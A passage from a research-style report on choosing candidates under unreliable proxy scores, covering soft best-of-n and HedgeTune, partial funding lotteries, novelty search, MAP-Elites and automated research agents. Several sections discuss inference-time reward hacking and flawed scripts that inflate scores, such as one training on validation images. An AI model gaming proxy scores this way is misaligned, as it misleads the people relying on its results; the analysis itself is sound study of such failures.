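The parameter λ is an inverse temperature. At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three candidates score 1, 2 and 3, the rule picks the best one 67 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 95 per cent at λ = 3.

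As n grows, the rule approaches the distribution with the highest expected score at a given KL divergence. In the normal model with r = 0.5, that distribution gains 1.07 standard deviations at 2.3 nats, compared with 0.99 for best-of-26 and 0.88 for the quantilizer.

However, it protects poorly against extreme scores. Suppose 99 sound scripts have standard normal scores and one flawed script scores 10. At λ = 1, the flawed script is chosen about 99 per cent of the time, whereas picking at random from the top ten would select it 10 per cent of the time. Replacing the scores with ranks before applying the formula solves this problem because the size of the lead no longer matters.

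### HedgeTune

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method called HedgeTune for choosing λ or n. It looks for the hacking threshold, the setting beyond which more selection lowers true value. The designer collects a set of candidates with both proxy scores and true values, and converts the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1. Let g(u) be the average true value at rank u. The expected true value under best-of-n is the integral of g(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹, and setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

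∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

For soft best-of-n, the condition is that the covariance between true value and rank, weighted by each candidate's chance of selection and averaged over draws, equals zero. Raising λ shifts probability towards higher ranks, which helps as long as higher-ranked candidates still tend to be better among those the rule is likely to pick.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with a true value proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. If the best candidate is worth 1, their formula puts the average value of best-of-n at 0.19 for n = 1, a peak of 0.68 for n = 12 or 13, and 0.32 for n = 80.

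HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the curve for best-of-n has at most one turning point, whatever the true values are. This is too strong as stated. Suppose candidates are worth 1 if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a valuable candidate 40 per cent of the time at n = 1, 61 per cent at n = 3, 7 per cent at n = 30 and 63 per cent at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if g rises to a single peak and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails for soft best-of-n and that tuning is harder there.

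In their first experiment, they generated 60,000 summaries of one online post and reversed the relationship between proxy and true scores at the top. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with the best λ improved the expected reward by 10 per cent over ordinary best-of-n, starting at about n = 50.

The second experiment followed OpenAI's gold-model design. Where ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and stayed there. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n also reached its peak, with fewer candidates. The soft rule has a practical advantage because a laboratory can still adjust how strongly it selects after drawing a large pool.

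Both methods need true values for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest substituting scores from a more expensive reward model or an AI judge, but calibration cannot correct errors that those scores share with the proxy. A small calibration sample will also usually miss rare flaws, and HedgeTune will then recommend stronger selection than is safe.

### Tests outside language models

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried soft selection on simulated robots. A policy proposed 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator with deliberate errors scored them. The researchers measured how often the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule.

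| Simulator error | No selection | Best-of-75 | Soft selection, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm responds too weakly | 43.8% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Robot arm responds too strongly | 43.8% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 43.8% | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Khattar and colleagues call the improvement modest, and it may be smaller than reported. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a difference of 4 points is only about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes are independent. The table also shows the best of four settings for each error, which tends to overstate the gains. With an error-free simulator, ordinary best-of-75 reached only 49.8 per cent, less than soft selection achieved with two of the faulty ones. Either chance contributed to the gains, or soft selection also compensated for flaws in the scoring rule, which covers only the next few steps. The best setting differed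 between the three errors, so a laboratory could not safely assume that a setting chosen for one score would suit another.

Research agents already make some random choices, but mainly to explore. An evolutionary search can draw some parents entirely at random, as OpenEvolve does, and can also make a program's chance of becoming a parent depend on its rank. Picking with equal probability from the top fraction of the population is the same operation as quantilizing, but it does not carry the same guarantee, because earlier selection has already shaped the population and the search usually returns its top scorer at the end.

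These experiments cover control tasks, text and robot movements, so how much random choice would help with research ideas or training scripts remains unknown. A laboratory that has checked 200 randomly drawn scripts could make a first comparison without running anything new. The average checked value of the 20 highest scorers estimates what a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would achieve, with a standard error of about 0.2 in the normal model with r = 0.5. However, 200 scripts would be too few to reliably detect the difference between 0.88 for the quantilizer and 0.77 for best-of-10.

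## Partial lotteries in research funding

Some research funders award part of their money by lot, usually after experts have reviewed the proposals. In these partial lotteries, the review determines which proposals are good enough, as the score does for a quantilizer, and the funder then chooses among those at random. Funders have run them since 2013, so there is some evidence on how they work, although much more of it concerns the applicants than the research.

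### How the draws work

The most common design sets a quality threshold and draws among all the proposals that pass. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funder to do this, in 2013, for its Explorer Grants. Under the council's *2024 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2023), proposals are checked for eligibility, a committee judges whether they fit the scheme's intent, and winners are then selected at random. Each grant is worth $150,000 over up to two years. The scheme is still running, and the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) lists seven winners from the university in the 2026 round.

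The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, adopted the same design in 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. Its Fellows assess every application against a threshold, and the winners are drawn at random from the roughly 60 per cent that pass. In 2025 the Academy announced that it would extend the trial to 2028 (*Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025). It made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications in the 2025–26 round, a success rate of 19 per cent. If 60 per cent passed the threshold again, each application in the draw had about a one in three chance.

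In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany introduced a partial lottery for "Experiment!", a scheme for bold ideas in the natural, life and technical sciences. A jury picked its favourites before the draw. In the first round, the foundation shortlisted 119 of 594 applications. The jury approved 17 of these directly, and 85 went into the lottery.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only at the funding line, where the money runs out. It tested this on a fellowship scheme from 2018 to 2020 and has allowed it in all its schemes since 2021. In one round in March 2021, the draw affected 9 of 278 proposals. SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* describes how staff put the proposals' numbers into opaque capsules, draw the capsules from a clear bowl and film the process.

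A weighted draw gives better proposals better odds. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) analyses a version with three tiers whose chances of funding are in the ratio 3:2:1. Volkswagen's procedure was a simple case in which the jury's favourites were guaranteed funding and the rest had equal chances.

### The argument from unreliable scores

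Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue that review panels cannot accurately rank good proposals, and that reviewers' biases matter more when money is scarce. They propose using peer review only to identify the strongest proposals, then choosing among those by lottery. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian study that supports the claim about ranking. It estimated that 59 per cent of funded grants would sometimes have missed out if different people had reviewed them.

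But an unreliable score can still contain information. In the normal model, suppose a funder supports 19 per cent of applicants, as the British Academy did. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true value, funding the top 19 per cent gains 0.71 standard deviations over a random choice, while drawing lots among the top 60 per cent gains 0.32. With a correlation of 0.2, the gains are 0.29 and 0.13. Drawing lots sacrifices less value when the scores are worse, but ranking still does better unless the correlation is zero.

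Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that if a funder knows the probabilities linking review scores to true quality, some fixed choice is always at least as good as any lottery. This is because a lottery's expected result is an average over the selections it could produce, and the best of those is at least as good as the average. So unreliable scores alone cannot show that a lottery would select better research. The case for one has to rest on something else, such as bias, applicants' behaviour or errors with unknown probabilities.

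### Effort wasted on competing

Gross and Bergstrom's argument concerns applicants' time. In their model, each researcher has a project of scientific value v and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal has a better chance but takes more time away from research, and good projects are easier to write up well. If η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, the researcher chooses x to maximize

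(v₀ + v) · η(x) − (1 − k) · c(v, x).

c is the research lost to writing proposals, k is the fraction of this loss that the researcher recovers because writing sharpens ideas, and v₀ is the private benefit of winning, such as a promotion. The funder wants to maximize the value of funded projects minus the research lost to writing, so v₀ doesn't count towards its goal.

In the model's simplest case, the panel ranks proposals perfectly. Every researcher whose project is good enough for funding then writes a proposal just strong enough to deter the researcher with the best project below that threshold, and everyone else does not apply. When there are fewer grants, the best excluded project is better, so deterring its researcher takes more work. The table applies this to Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative values and costs, with the best possible project worth 1. In both cases the funder supports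 15 per cent of researchers.

| Per grant | Competition | Draw among the top 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the funded project | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Research lost to writing | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain if v₀ = 0 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Net gain if v₀ = 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.09 |

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the draw funds worse projects than a competition but leaves science better off, because a place in the draw is worth only a third of a grant and researchers put less work into winning one. With a private benefit of 0.25, the competition destroys more research than it funds. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the net gain per grant depends on the share of proposals that qualify for the draw, not the share that win. In their numerical results, tiered draws fall between a competition and a simple draw in both value and waste.

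Real panels make mistakes, which narrows the gap because strong applicants have less reason to perfect a proposal if the panel can't tell the difference. The model's numbers are not fitted to data. The model predicts that effort depends more on the prize and the number of awards than on the application form, and some experience fits this. When an Australian funder halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them.

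### Whether lotteries slow the spread of poor methods

The most direct test of the Goodhart question is a simulation. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, model 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, a tenth of which are true. Each laboratory has its own false positive rate, which starts at 5 per cent. The simulation repeats three steps:

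1. Every laboratory with money runs a study and tries to publish the result. In the basic version, journals accept all positive results and no negative ones.
2. An old laboratory closes. A new one copies the methods of the most published of ten randomly chosen laboratories, with a small random change.
3. Ten randomly chosen laboratories apply for a grant, and one of them gets it.

The number of publications is a proxy for good science. Careless laboratories get more positive results, so they publish more and new laboratories copy them more often, even if nobody cheats.

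When the grant went to the applicant with the most publications, poor methods took over. When it went to a random applicant, they spread more slowly, but the final result was no better. Giving the grant to the applicant with the lowest false positive rate kept false findings rare, especially when grants were small and laboratories had to win many of them. A lottery limited to reasonably rigorous laboratories also worked. In many cases, excluding only those with a false positive rate of 30 per cent or more cut the share of false findings in the literature by 60 per cent, compared with an open lottery. (Smaldino and colleagues issued a correction in August 2019, which anyone using the exact figures should consult.)

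A lottery alone fails because it removes the publication count only from the funding decision. New laboratories still copy the most published ones, and funding has to favour rigour to counteract this.

The size of the benefit also depends on what journals do. Suppose laboratories drift to the worst methods that still qualify for funding. If journals publish only positive results and reviewers catch no errors, a 30 per cent limit lowers the share of published findings that are false from 92 to 77 per cent. If journals publish half of the negative results and reviewers catch half of the errors, the same limit lowers the share from 85 to 26 per cent.

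The funder in the model has a large advantage over actual funders because its threshold uses each laboratory's real false positive rate. Actual funders would have to infer rigour from signs such as preregistration or open data, and Smaldino and colleagues warn that applicants may game automated assessments. The simulation therefore supports combining a lottery with a trustworthy check of rigour, but provides little evidence about lotteries with weak checks.

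### Deciding who enters the draw

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, propose a statistical rule for deciding which proposals are close enough to the funding line to enter a lottery. Their Bayesian model of the reviewers' scores accounts for some reviewers being stricter than others. It gives each proposal an expected rank and a credible interval, a range that probably contains its true rank. The provisional funding line lies at the expected rank of the last proposal that the budget covers. The funder accepts proposals whose whole interval is better than the line, rejects those whose whole interval is worse, and draws lots among the rest.

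Goldberg and colleagues object that, by their theorem, a funder who trusts such a model doesn't need to draw lots. They assume instead that the funder has only a range of possible quality for each proposal, with no probabilities within it. Any ranking that fits the ranges could then be the true one. Their method, MERIT, sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximize the expected number of truly top proposals funded under the least favourable ranking. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose whole range is higher.

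Suppose that a funder has two grants for five proposals. The last three columns show each proposal's chance of funding.

| Proposal | Range | Estimate | Draw above a threshold of 4 | Swiss rule | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7–9 | 8 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 5–7.5 | 6.25 | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| C | 4–6 | 5 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| D | 4–6 | 5 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| E | 1–3 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

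The threshold draw rejects A half the time, and when it does, it funds C or D, which are clearly worse. Under the Swiss rule, the funding line is at 6.25, the second-highest estimate. Only B's range includes the line, so no draw is necessary. MERIT always funds A, because only B could be better than A. The second-best proposal could be B, C or D, so MERIT gives them equal chances.

Under the least favourable ranking, MERIT funds an average of 1.33 of the best two proposals, and the other two methods fund 1. But if each proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, B belongs in the top two 83 per cent of the time. The Swiss rule then funds 1.83 of the best two on average, while MERIT still funds 1.33. Protecting against a wrong model can therefore lead MERIT to fund fewer of the best proposals when the model is right. But in the simulations by Goldberg and colleagues, which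 used a model like the Swiss one, MERIT did about as well as the other methods.

Under the Swiss rule, small changes can also shift a proposal's chances sharply. If B's estimate were 5.9 instead of 6.25, the line would fall inside the ranges of C and D, and B's chance would drop from certainty to one in three. Goldberg and colleagues found a similar effect in real Swiss data from 2020, where increasing the number of grants from 89 to 90 lowered some proposals' chances from 75 to 52 per cent.

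### What the trials have measured

The best evidence is about the number of applications. The British Academy received about 600 per round before the trial and over 1,100 in the latest round it reported in April 2025. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation ...*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships, before and after the change, and estimated that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year.

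The applicants also became more diverse. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 per cent. Most of the change in awards seems to come from the change in who applied. If these applicants had only kept their earlier success rate relative to others, their share of awards would still have risen to about 16 per cent. This is consistent with an analysis of earlier rounds by Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, which found that random allocation would have made no difference to awards by gender, ethnicity, institution or geography, according to Campus Morning Mail's *brits trial lucky dip for research funding*.

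The Volkswagen Foundation commissioned an evaluation by Dagmar Simon and Martina Röbbecke, who interviewed grant holders and examined approvals from before and after the draw was introduced. They concluded that the procedure can increase diversity and reduce the risk of bias, and that it suits schemes for groundbreaking research. A comparison over time cannot fully separate the effect of the draw from other changes in who applied.

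There is less evidence that lotteries save reviewers' time. The British Academy wanted to reduce the burden on its assessors, but they still have to read every application. With 1,100 applications instead of 600, the time per application would have to fall by 45 per cent to keep the total the same. Drawing lots before review avoids this problem because reviewers read only the proposals drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* found lower estimated costs in a German scheme that works this way.

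Researchers seem to accept partial lotteries fairly well. The SNSF says that applicants in its pilot generally accepted the decisions. In *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025), the head of the British Academy says that rejected applicants accept the outcome more readily. According to Wang, applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured randomization by about two to one, and surveys of scientists found that they reject purely random funding but accept a draw after peer review. Some of this evidence comes from funders themselves or from people who chose to enter a lottery, so it may overstate acceptance.

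There is hardly any evidence on the quality of the research that partial lotteries fund. The British Academy extended its trial partly because three years was too short to judge grants that last up to two. Wang reports on ordinary grants from a US health institute, which used government stimulus money to fund 165 projects that it would otherwise have rejected. Their citation impact per dollar did not clearly differ from that of 458 projects above the funding line. This suggests that the line did not sharply separate the two groups by quality, though it doesn't prove that they were equally good.

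### Lost information, legitimacy and weak applications

Wang's own study tests how much information a draw discards, using 10,625 papers that the ICLR conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. It compares ways of choosing which of them to accept if the conference had more places. The outcome is a paper's citation percentile after two years among that year's submissions. With extra places equal to 10 per cent of the accepted papers, choosing the papers with the highest average review scores beat a draw among all the rejected papers by 6.6 percentile points (95 per cent interval 4.1 to 8.7).

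That is a real loss, but most funders don't draw among everything they would otherwise reject. Wang's figures also allow a rough estimate of the loss from a narrower draw. With half as many extra places, strict ranking gained 7.0 points. Filling those places at random from the top-ranked group twice that size would have gained about 6.6, only 0.4 less. With a tenth as many places, ranking gained 10.7 points, and drawing from the same group would have gained about 4 points less. These differences are uncertain, and Wang could not verify citation records for three in ten of the papers. Average citations may also miss the rare breakthroughs that many lotteries are meant to fund.

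Some funders give each reviewer one decisive vote, often called a golden ticket, to fund work that would otherwise be rejected. After adjusting for the average score, the papers Wang selected for having one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than papers drawn at random.

A second objection, which *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* considers valid, is that lotteries could damage public trust and frustrate researchers who want merit to decide. The SNSF replies that it uses the draw only for proposals it can't otherwise separate, and that chance is then fairer than the reviewers' unconscious preferences. It also tells applicants when a draw decided their case, so those who lose at least learn that their proposal was very good. The reply is weaker for a draw among all proposals above a low threshold, which can reject a clearly better proposal, like A in the example.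 DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, lists the lack of feedback and the failure to distinguish proposals by quality as weaknesses of a pure lottery.

Lotteries may also attract weak applications, because a mediocre proposal that passes the quality threshold has the same chance of funding as an excellent one. The British Academy's pass rate has stayed around 60 per cent in every round of the trial, so the quality of applications has apparently not collapsed as their number grew. But the pass rate could also stay steady if quality fell and assessors gradually became more lenient, and it does not show whether quality has declined among the proposals that pass.

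### Draws in an automated pipeline

Gross and Bergstrom's argument applies least to a pipeline, because the pipeline's candidates are not researchers with other work to do. A designer who thinks an agent uses too much compute to polish papers can also limit that directly.

The result from Smaldino and colleagues is more relevant, because an evolutionary search also copies its most successful members. A pipeline that allocates computing at random but still breeds new programs from the top scorers resembles the lottery that failed. The simulation suggests that it would help to make candidates pass a check of rigour that the score does not influence, such as a test on held-out data, before they enter the draw.

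When papers are easy to generate, the threshold has to screen out more weak ones. Suppose that 10 per cent of a pipeline's papers deserve acceptance, and that the threshold is the Automated Reviewer described earlier, which accepts about 84 per cent of good papers and 52 per cent of bad ones. Only about 15 per cent of the papers in the draw would then be good. Generating more papers would not improve that share, and training the generator to produce papers that the reviewer accepts could lower it.

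Designers also need to limit how many entries each applicant or idea gets in the draw. The Health Research Council of New Zealand allows each researcher one application as lead investigator, according to its *2026 Explorer Grants* page. The equivalent for a pipeline is to group variants of one idea before the draw, as with a quantilizer, and to limit how often a losing candidate can re-enter. If a flawed candidate passes the threshold and has a one in three chance in each draw, it has about a 70 per cent chance of winning at least once in three draws.

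Funders usually see results only for the proposals they fund, so they can't easily tell whether their scores predict anything. A pipeline that makes repeated draws can also run and check some candidates it would normally reject. Those results can show at which scores the ranking is still informative, and so how wide the draw should be.

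## Searching for novelty and variety instead of the highest score

A random draw among good candidates still relies on the score to decide which candidates are good. Novelty search ignores the score during the search and keeps candidates that differ from earlier ones. Quality-diversity search, a milder approach, uses the score but compares each candidate only with others of the same kind. Both methods come from evolutionary computation, which improves programs or designs by repeatedly copying, altering and selecting them.

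### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steers each robot, and an evolutionary program produces new networks by altering earlier ones. The usual way to select parents is by how close each robot ends up to the goal. Novelty search selects them as follows:

1. It records each robot's behaviour, which in this experiment is the point where the robot stops.
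2. It finds the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the current population and in an archive of robots that were highly novel when they first appeared.
3. It computes the robot's novelty as its average distance from them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).
4. It adds the robot to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
5. It breeds the next robots from the most novel ones.
6. It stops when a robot reaches the goal. This is the only use it makes of the goal.

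The table shows how many runs solved each maze. The third maze is the hard one with two outer walls removed.

| Maze | Novelty search | Selection by closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Selection by closeness succeeded three times in the hard maze, or four times according to another passage of the paper. In the medium maze, it needed about 56,000 robots on average to find a solution, while novelty search needed about 18,000.

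The hard maze has dead ends that run close to the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. A robot that sets off along the real route therefore scores worse than one stuck in a dead end, and selection removes it. Lehman and Stanley call such a score deceptive.

Deception differs from the failures described so far. The score has no noise and is correctly highest for a robot at the goal, but it is wrong about which unfinished solutions are worth building on. Best-of-n with independent candidates avoids this problem because it never builds on its winners. A research pipeline that does build on them could easily run into it. For example, a new network design may perform worse than a well-tuned old one until someone tunes it too, and a search that keeps only immediate improvements will discard the new design.

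### MAP-Elites on a small grid of ideas

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, now the most widely used quality-diversity method. Mouret and Clune described their data as preliminary and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions about the method's performance.

The designer first chooses features that define what counts as a different kind of candidate, and divides them into a grid. Suppose a pipeline is looking for ways to improve an image classifier. It sorts ideas by what they change and by how long training takes, and scores them by validation accuracy. After some random initial ideas, the grid might look like this:

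| Training time | Changes the data | Changes the network | Changes the training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 84% | 81% | 86% |
| Over an hour | 85% | empty | 88% |

MAP-Elites then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent at random from the occupied cells, each with the same probability.
2. It alters the parent to make a new idea.
3. It tests the new idea, which gives both its score and its cell.
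4. It keeps the new idea if the cell is empty or if the idea beats the current occupant, called the elite. Otherwise it discards the idea.

Suppose the pipeline picks the network idea that scored 81 per cent and produces a larger network that trains for two hours and reaches 83 per cent. The new idea fills the empty cell, although four of the five existing ideas score higher. Next, the pipeline alters the best training method and gets a slow variant that reaches 87 per cent. It discards this variant because the idea already in that cell scores higher, even though the variant beats every other idea in the grid.

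Here the idea that scored 88 per cent is the parent of one new idea in five, and of one in six once the grid is full, whereas a hill-climber would build only on that idea.

### How much a grid weakens selection

Sorting candidates into cells stops different kinds from competing with each other, but each cell still keeps its highest scorer. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 independent scripts spread evenly over 25 cells, so each elite is the highest scorer of 40. In the normal model with r = 0.5, the average elite is worth 1.08 standard deviations more than an average script, and its score overstates its value by 3.2 standard deviations. For the top scorer among all 1,000, those figures are 1.62 and 4.9, as given earlier.

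But the top-scoring candidate always occupies a cell. If the laboratory takes the elite with the highest score, it gets the same script that best-of-1,000 would have chosen. With independent candidates, a grid therefore weakens selection only if the laboratory uses elites from several cells or chooses among them by something other than the highest score.

A grid can protect well against rare flawed candidates with very high scores if the flaw occurs in only one kind of candidate. Suppose one script in 1,000 is flawed and outscores every sound one. Best-of-1,000 then picks a flawed script 63 per cent of the time. If the flaw can occur in only one of the grid's 25 cells, a randomly chosen elite is flawed at most 4 per cent of the time, however long the search runs.

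If the flaw can occur in any kind of script, the protection weakens as the number of scripts per cell grows. About 4 per cent of the elites are flawed with 40 scripts per cell, and 98 per cent with 4,000.

Flaws can also spread between cells, because a parent in one cell can have offspring in another. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that elites with very different behaviour probably share much of their underlying design. If they are right, the elites could also share a trick that falsely raises their scores.

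### Lucky elites and how to remove them

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, examine what happens when the same candidate gets different results from one test to the next. MAP-Elites tests each candidate only once, so a candidate that enters the grid through a lucky result keeps its inflated score until another candidate in its cell beats it. Hu and Tang suspected the same lock-in in self-improvement loops, but here it can happen in every cell. Citing earlier studies, Flageat and Cully say that most of the final collection can consist of lucky candidates that perform worse than their scores suggest.

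Noise can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. This matters most for empty cells, where any candidate is kept. Suppose no script in a search belongs in a certain cell, and each script has a 1 per cent chance of landing in a wrong cell, with the other 24 cells equally likely. The cell has a 34 per cent chance of being occupied after 1,000 scripts and a 98 per cent chance after 10,000. The grid would then overstate the variety of solutions found.

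To measure the real quality of a grid, Flageat and Cully test every elite 512 times, take the median results, and use these to fill a new grid. That is feasible for a fast robot simulator but not for training runs that take hours. The remedies that work during the search differ in where they spend extra tests:

| Method | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | Tests every candidate the same number of times and uses the average | Spends as much on poor candidates as on good ones |
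| Adaptive-Sampling | Retests an elite whenever a new candidate challenges it | Tests have to run one after another |
| Archive-sampling | Retests the whole grid in every round | Works only with a fairly small grid |
| Deep-Grid | Keeps several candidates per cell and lets any newcomer replace one of them | Has trouble settling on the best candidates |

Justesen and colleagues introduced Adaptive-Sampling. As Flageat and Cully describe it, a challenger must be tested as many times as a cell's elite before it can replace that elite, although the method drops unpromising challengers sooner. It also discards elites that land in other cells too often, and replaces them from a few reserves kept in each cell. Deep-Grid does not need to test the same candidate repeatedly. It keeps several candidates in each cell and relies on the assumption that similar candidates have similar results, so they serve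 as approximate repeats of one another.

The normal model gives a rough estimate of what fixed sampling can achieve on the same budget. If the pipeline tests 250 scripts four times each instead of 1,000 scripts once, each elite is the best of ten. Its average true value rises only from 1.08 to 1.16, but its score overstates that value by 0.9 instead of 3.2. Retesting therefore mainly helps a laboratory judge how good its elites are. It cannot expose a script that trains on the validation images.

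The more recent *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) treats these mechanisms as interchangeable parts. It reports that adding such parts to an established quality-diversity algorithm greatly improved performance on noisy tasks without using more tests.

### Novelty is also a proxy

Lehman and Stanley describe novelty as a proxy for stepping stones, the intermediate results that eventually lead to a solution. Like any proxy, it can mislead, because a result can be novel without being a stepping stone. When they removed two walls from the hard maze, robots could leave it and stop anywhere in the empty space outside. Stopping in a slightly different spot there counted as novel but required no skill at navigating the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than selection by closeness.

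Novelty search also depends on how the designer describes behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in very different places counted as the same. When they divided the maze into 16 squares and recorded only where each robot stopped, the search took about three times as long as before but nearly always succeeded. A crude measure of difference can work if it separates the dead ends from the real route.

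A language model can produce text that looks different much more easily than it can produce different research. An automated measure that compares an idea's wording with that of earlier ideas may reward new vocabulary for an old method. OpenEvolve, the evolutionary search tested in FML-bench, defines its cells by the length of a program's code and how much its text differs from that of other programs. An agent could therefore reach a new cell by adding code that does nothing.

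Rewarding novelty may also make the proxy score less reliable. The caution method described earlier lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses because reward models tend to misjudge them. Novelty search instead looks for unfamiliar candidates. This is harmless in a maze, where anyone can see whether a robot has reached the goal. A research pipeline has no such test, so it would probably use an AI reviewer or a validation score to pick something from its archive. That would be best-of-n selection again, with candidates unlike any that people have checked the score on.

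### Learning from executed ideas

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using experimental results to improve research ideas. Researchers spent about 100 hours on each idea in the earlier study Si led, but here software turned the ideas into code and ran the experiments. One task was to train a small language model to the lowest validation loss in 25 minutes. The other was to improve a method for teaching a language model mathematics, scored by validation accuracy.

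In the first approach, they used reinforcement learning to train the idea generator, a model with 30 billion parameters. The average score rose on both tasks. On the mathematics task, it rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. But the best score in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

The generator had learned to propose safe ideas. At the start of training on the language-model task, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, swapping one normalization layer for another or averaging the model's weights over training. By the end, 119 of 128 were. Its reasoning also became shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, and a failed run scored 0.

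This is expected from a method that rewards the average. Suppose a safe idea always runs and reaches an accuracy of 0.50, while an ambitious one runs half the time and reaches 0.60 when it does. The ambitious idea's average reward is only 0.30, so training favours the safe one. A laboratory that tries 256 ideas and keeps the best would prefer the ambitious kind. This can happen even when the score is entirely accurate, so better measurement would not fix it. Si and colleagues briefly tried adding a penalty for similar ideas, but saw no clear gain in the first rounds and stopped.

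The second approach was an evolutionary search that left the language model unchanged. In each round after the first, the model wrote some ideas as variants of those that had beaten the baseline, and was told to make the rest completely different from a random sample of earlier ideas. The share of variants started at half and rose over ten rounds.

| Task | Baseline | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
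|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the language model to a set loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

With GPT-5 on the language-model task, the search also clearly outperformed best-of-n for the same number of ideas, up to 240. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while the other two language models tested levelled off early.

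The gain over the baseline in mathematics is far too large to be luck, but luck could explain the lead over the best human, a student on a university course. The search tested 500 ideas and reported the best one's accuracy on the same validation set that had guided the search. If each measured accuracy had a standard error of 1 percentage point, the best of 500 equally good ideas would look 3 points better than it was.

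The results also do not prove that variety is why the evolutionary search did better. The evolutionary search used stronger language models than reinforcement learning did. It also combined building on good ideas with prompting for new ones, and the comparison with best-of-n does not separate their effects.

### Variety in six research agents

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, keeps variety by dividing its programs into separate populations, called islands, and sorting them in the style of MAP-Elites. In OpenEvolve, an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve's published design, each island has its own grid of 25 cells, and the islands regularly exchange their best programs. However, most parent programs come from an archive of top scorers chosen regardless of cell, so the search still mainly favours the highest scores.

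OpenEvolve did not do especially well on FML-bench. Zou and colleagues ran each agent three times per task, 324 runs in total. For most tasks, they measured improvement on held-out data as a fraction of the score's full range. OpenEvolve averaged 0.151, compared with 0.193 for the tree-search version of The AI Scientist and 0.192 for Autoresearch, the greedy hill-climber. Nearly three-quarters of the gap between OpenEvolve and Autoresearch comes from one privacy task, on which OpenEvolve scored 0.032 and Autoresearch scored 0.575.

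Zou and colleagues also measured how varied each run was. They converted every program into a list of numbers that reflects its structure, grouped similar programs, and divided the number of groups by the number of working programs. This measure had a correlation of 0.01 with final improvement (p = 0.82). Runs did slightly better if they moved further from the starting program (correlation 0.12) and if their changes lay in fewer directions (−0.14). These two correlations are weak evidence because the researchers tested 12 measures, and chance could produce one or two results like these.

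OpenEvolve had the most varied programs of the six agents but stayed closest to the starting program. Its grid seems to have preserved many small variations instead of new approaches. It also had the largest gap between validation and held-out improvement. The gap doesn't indicate direction, but it doesn't support the idea that a grid protects against overfitting.

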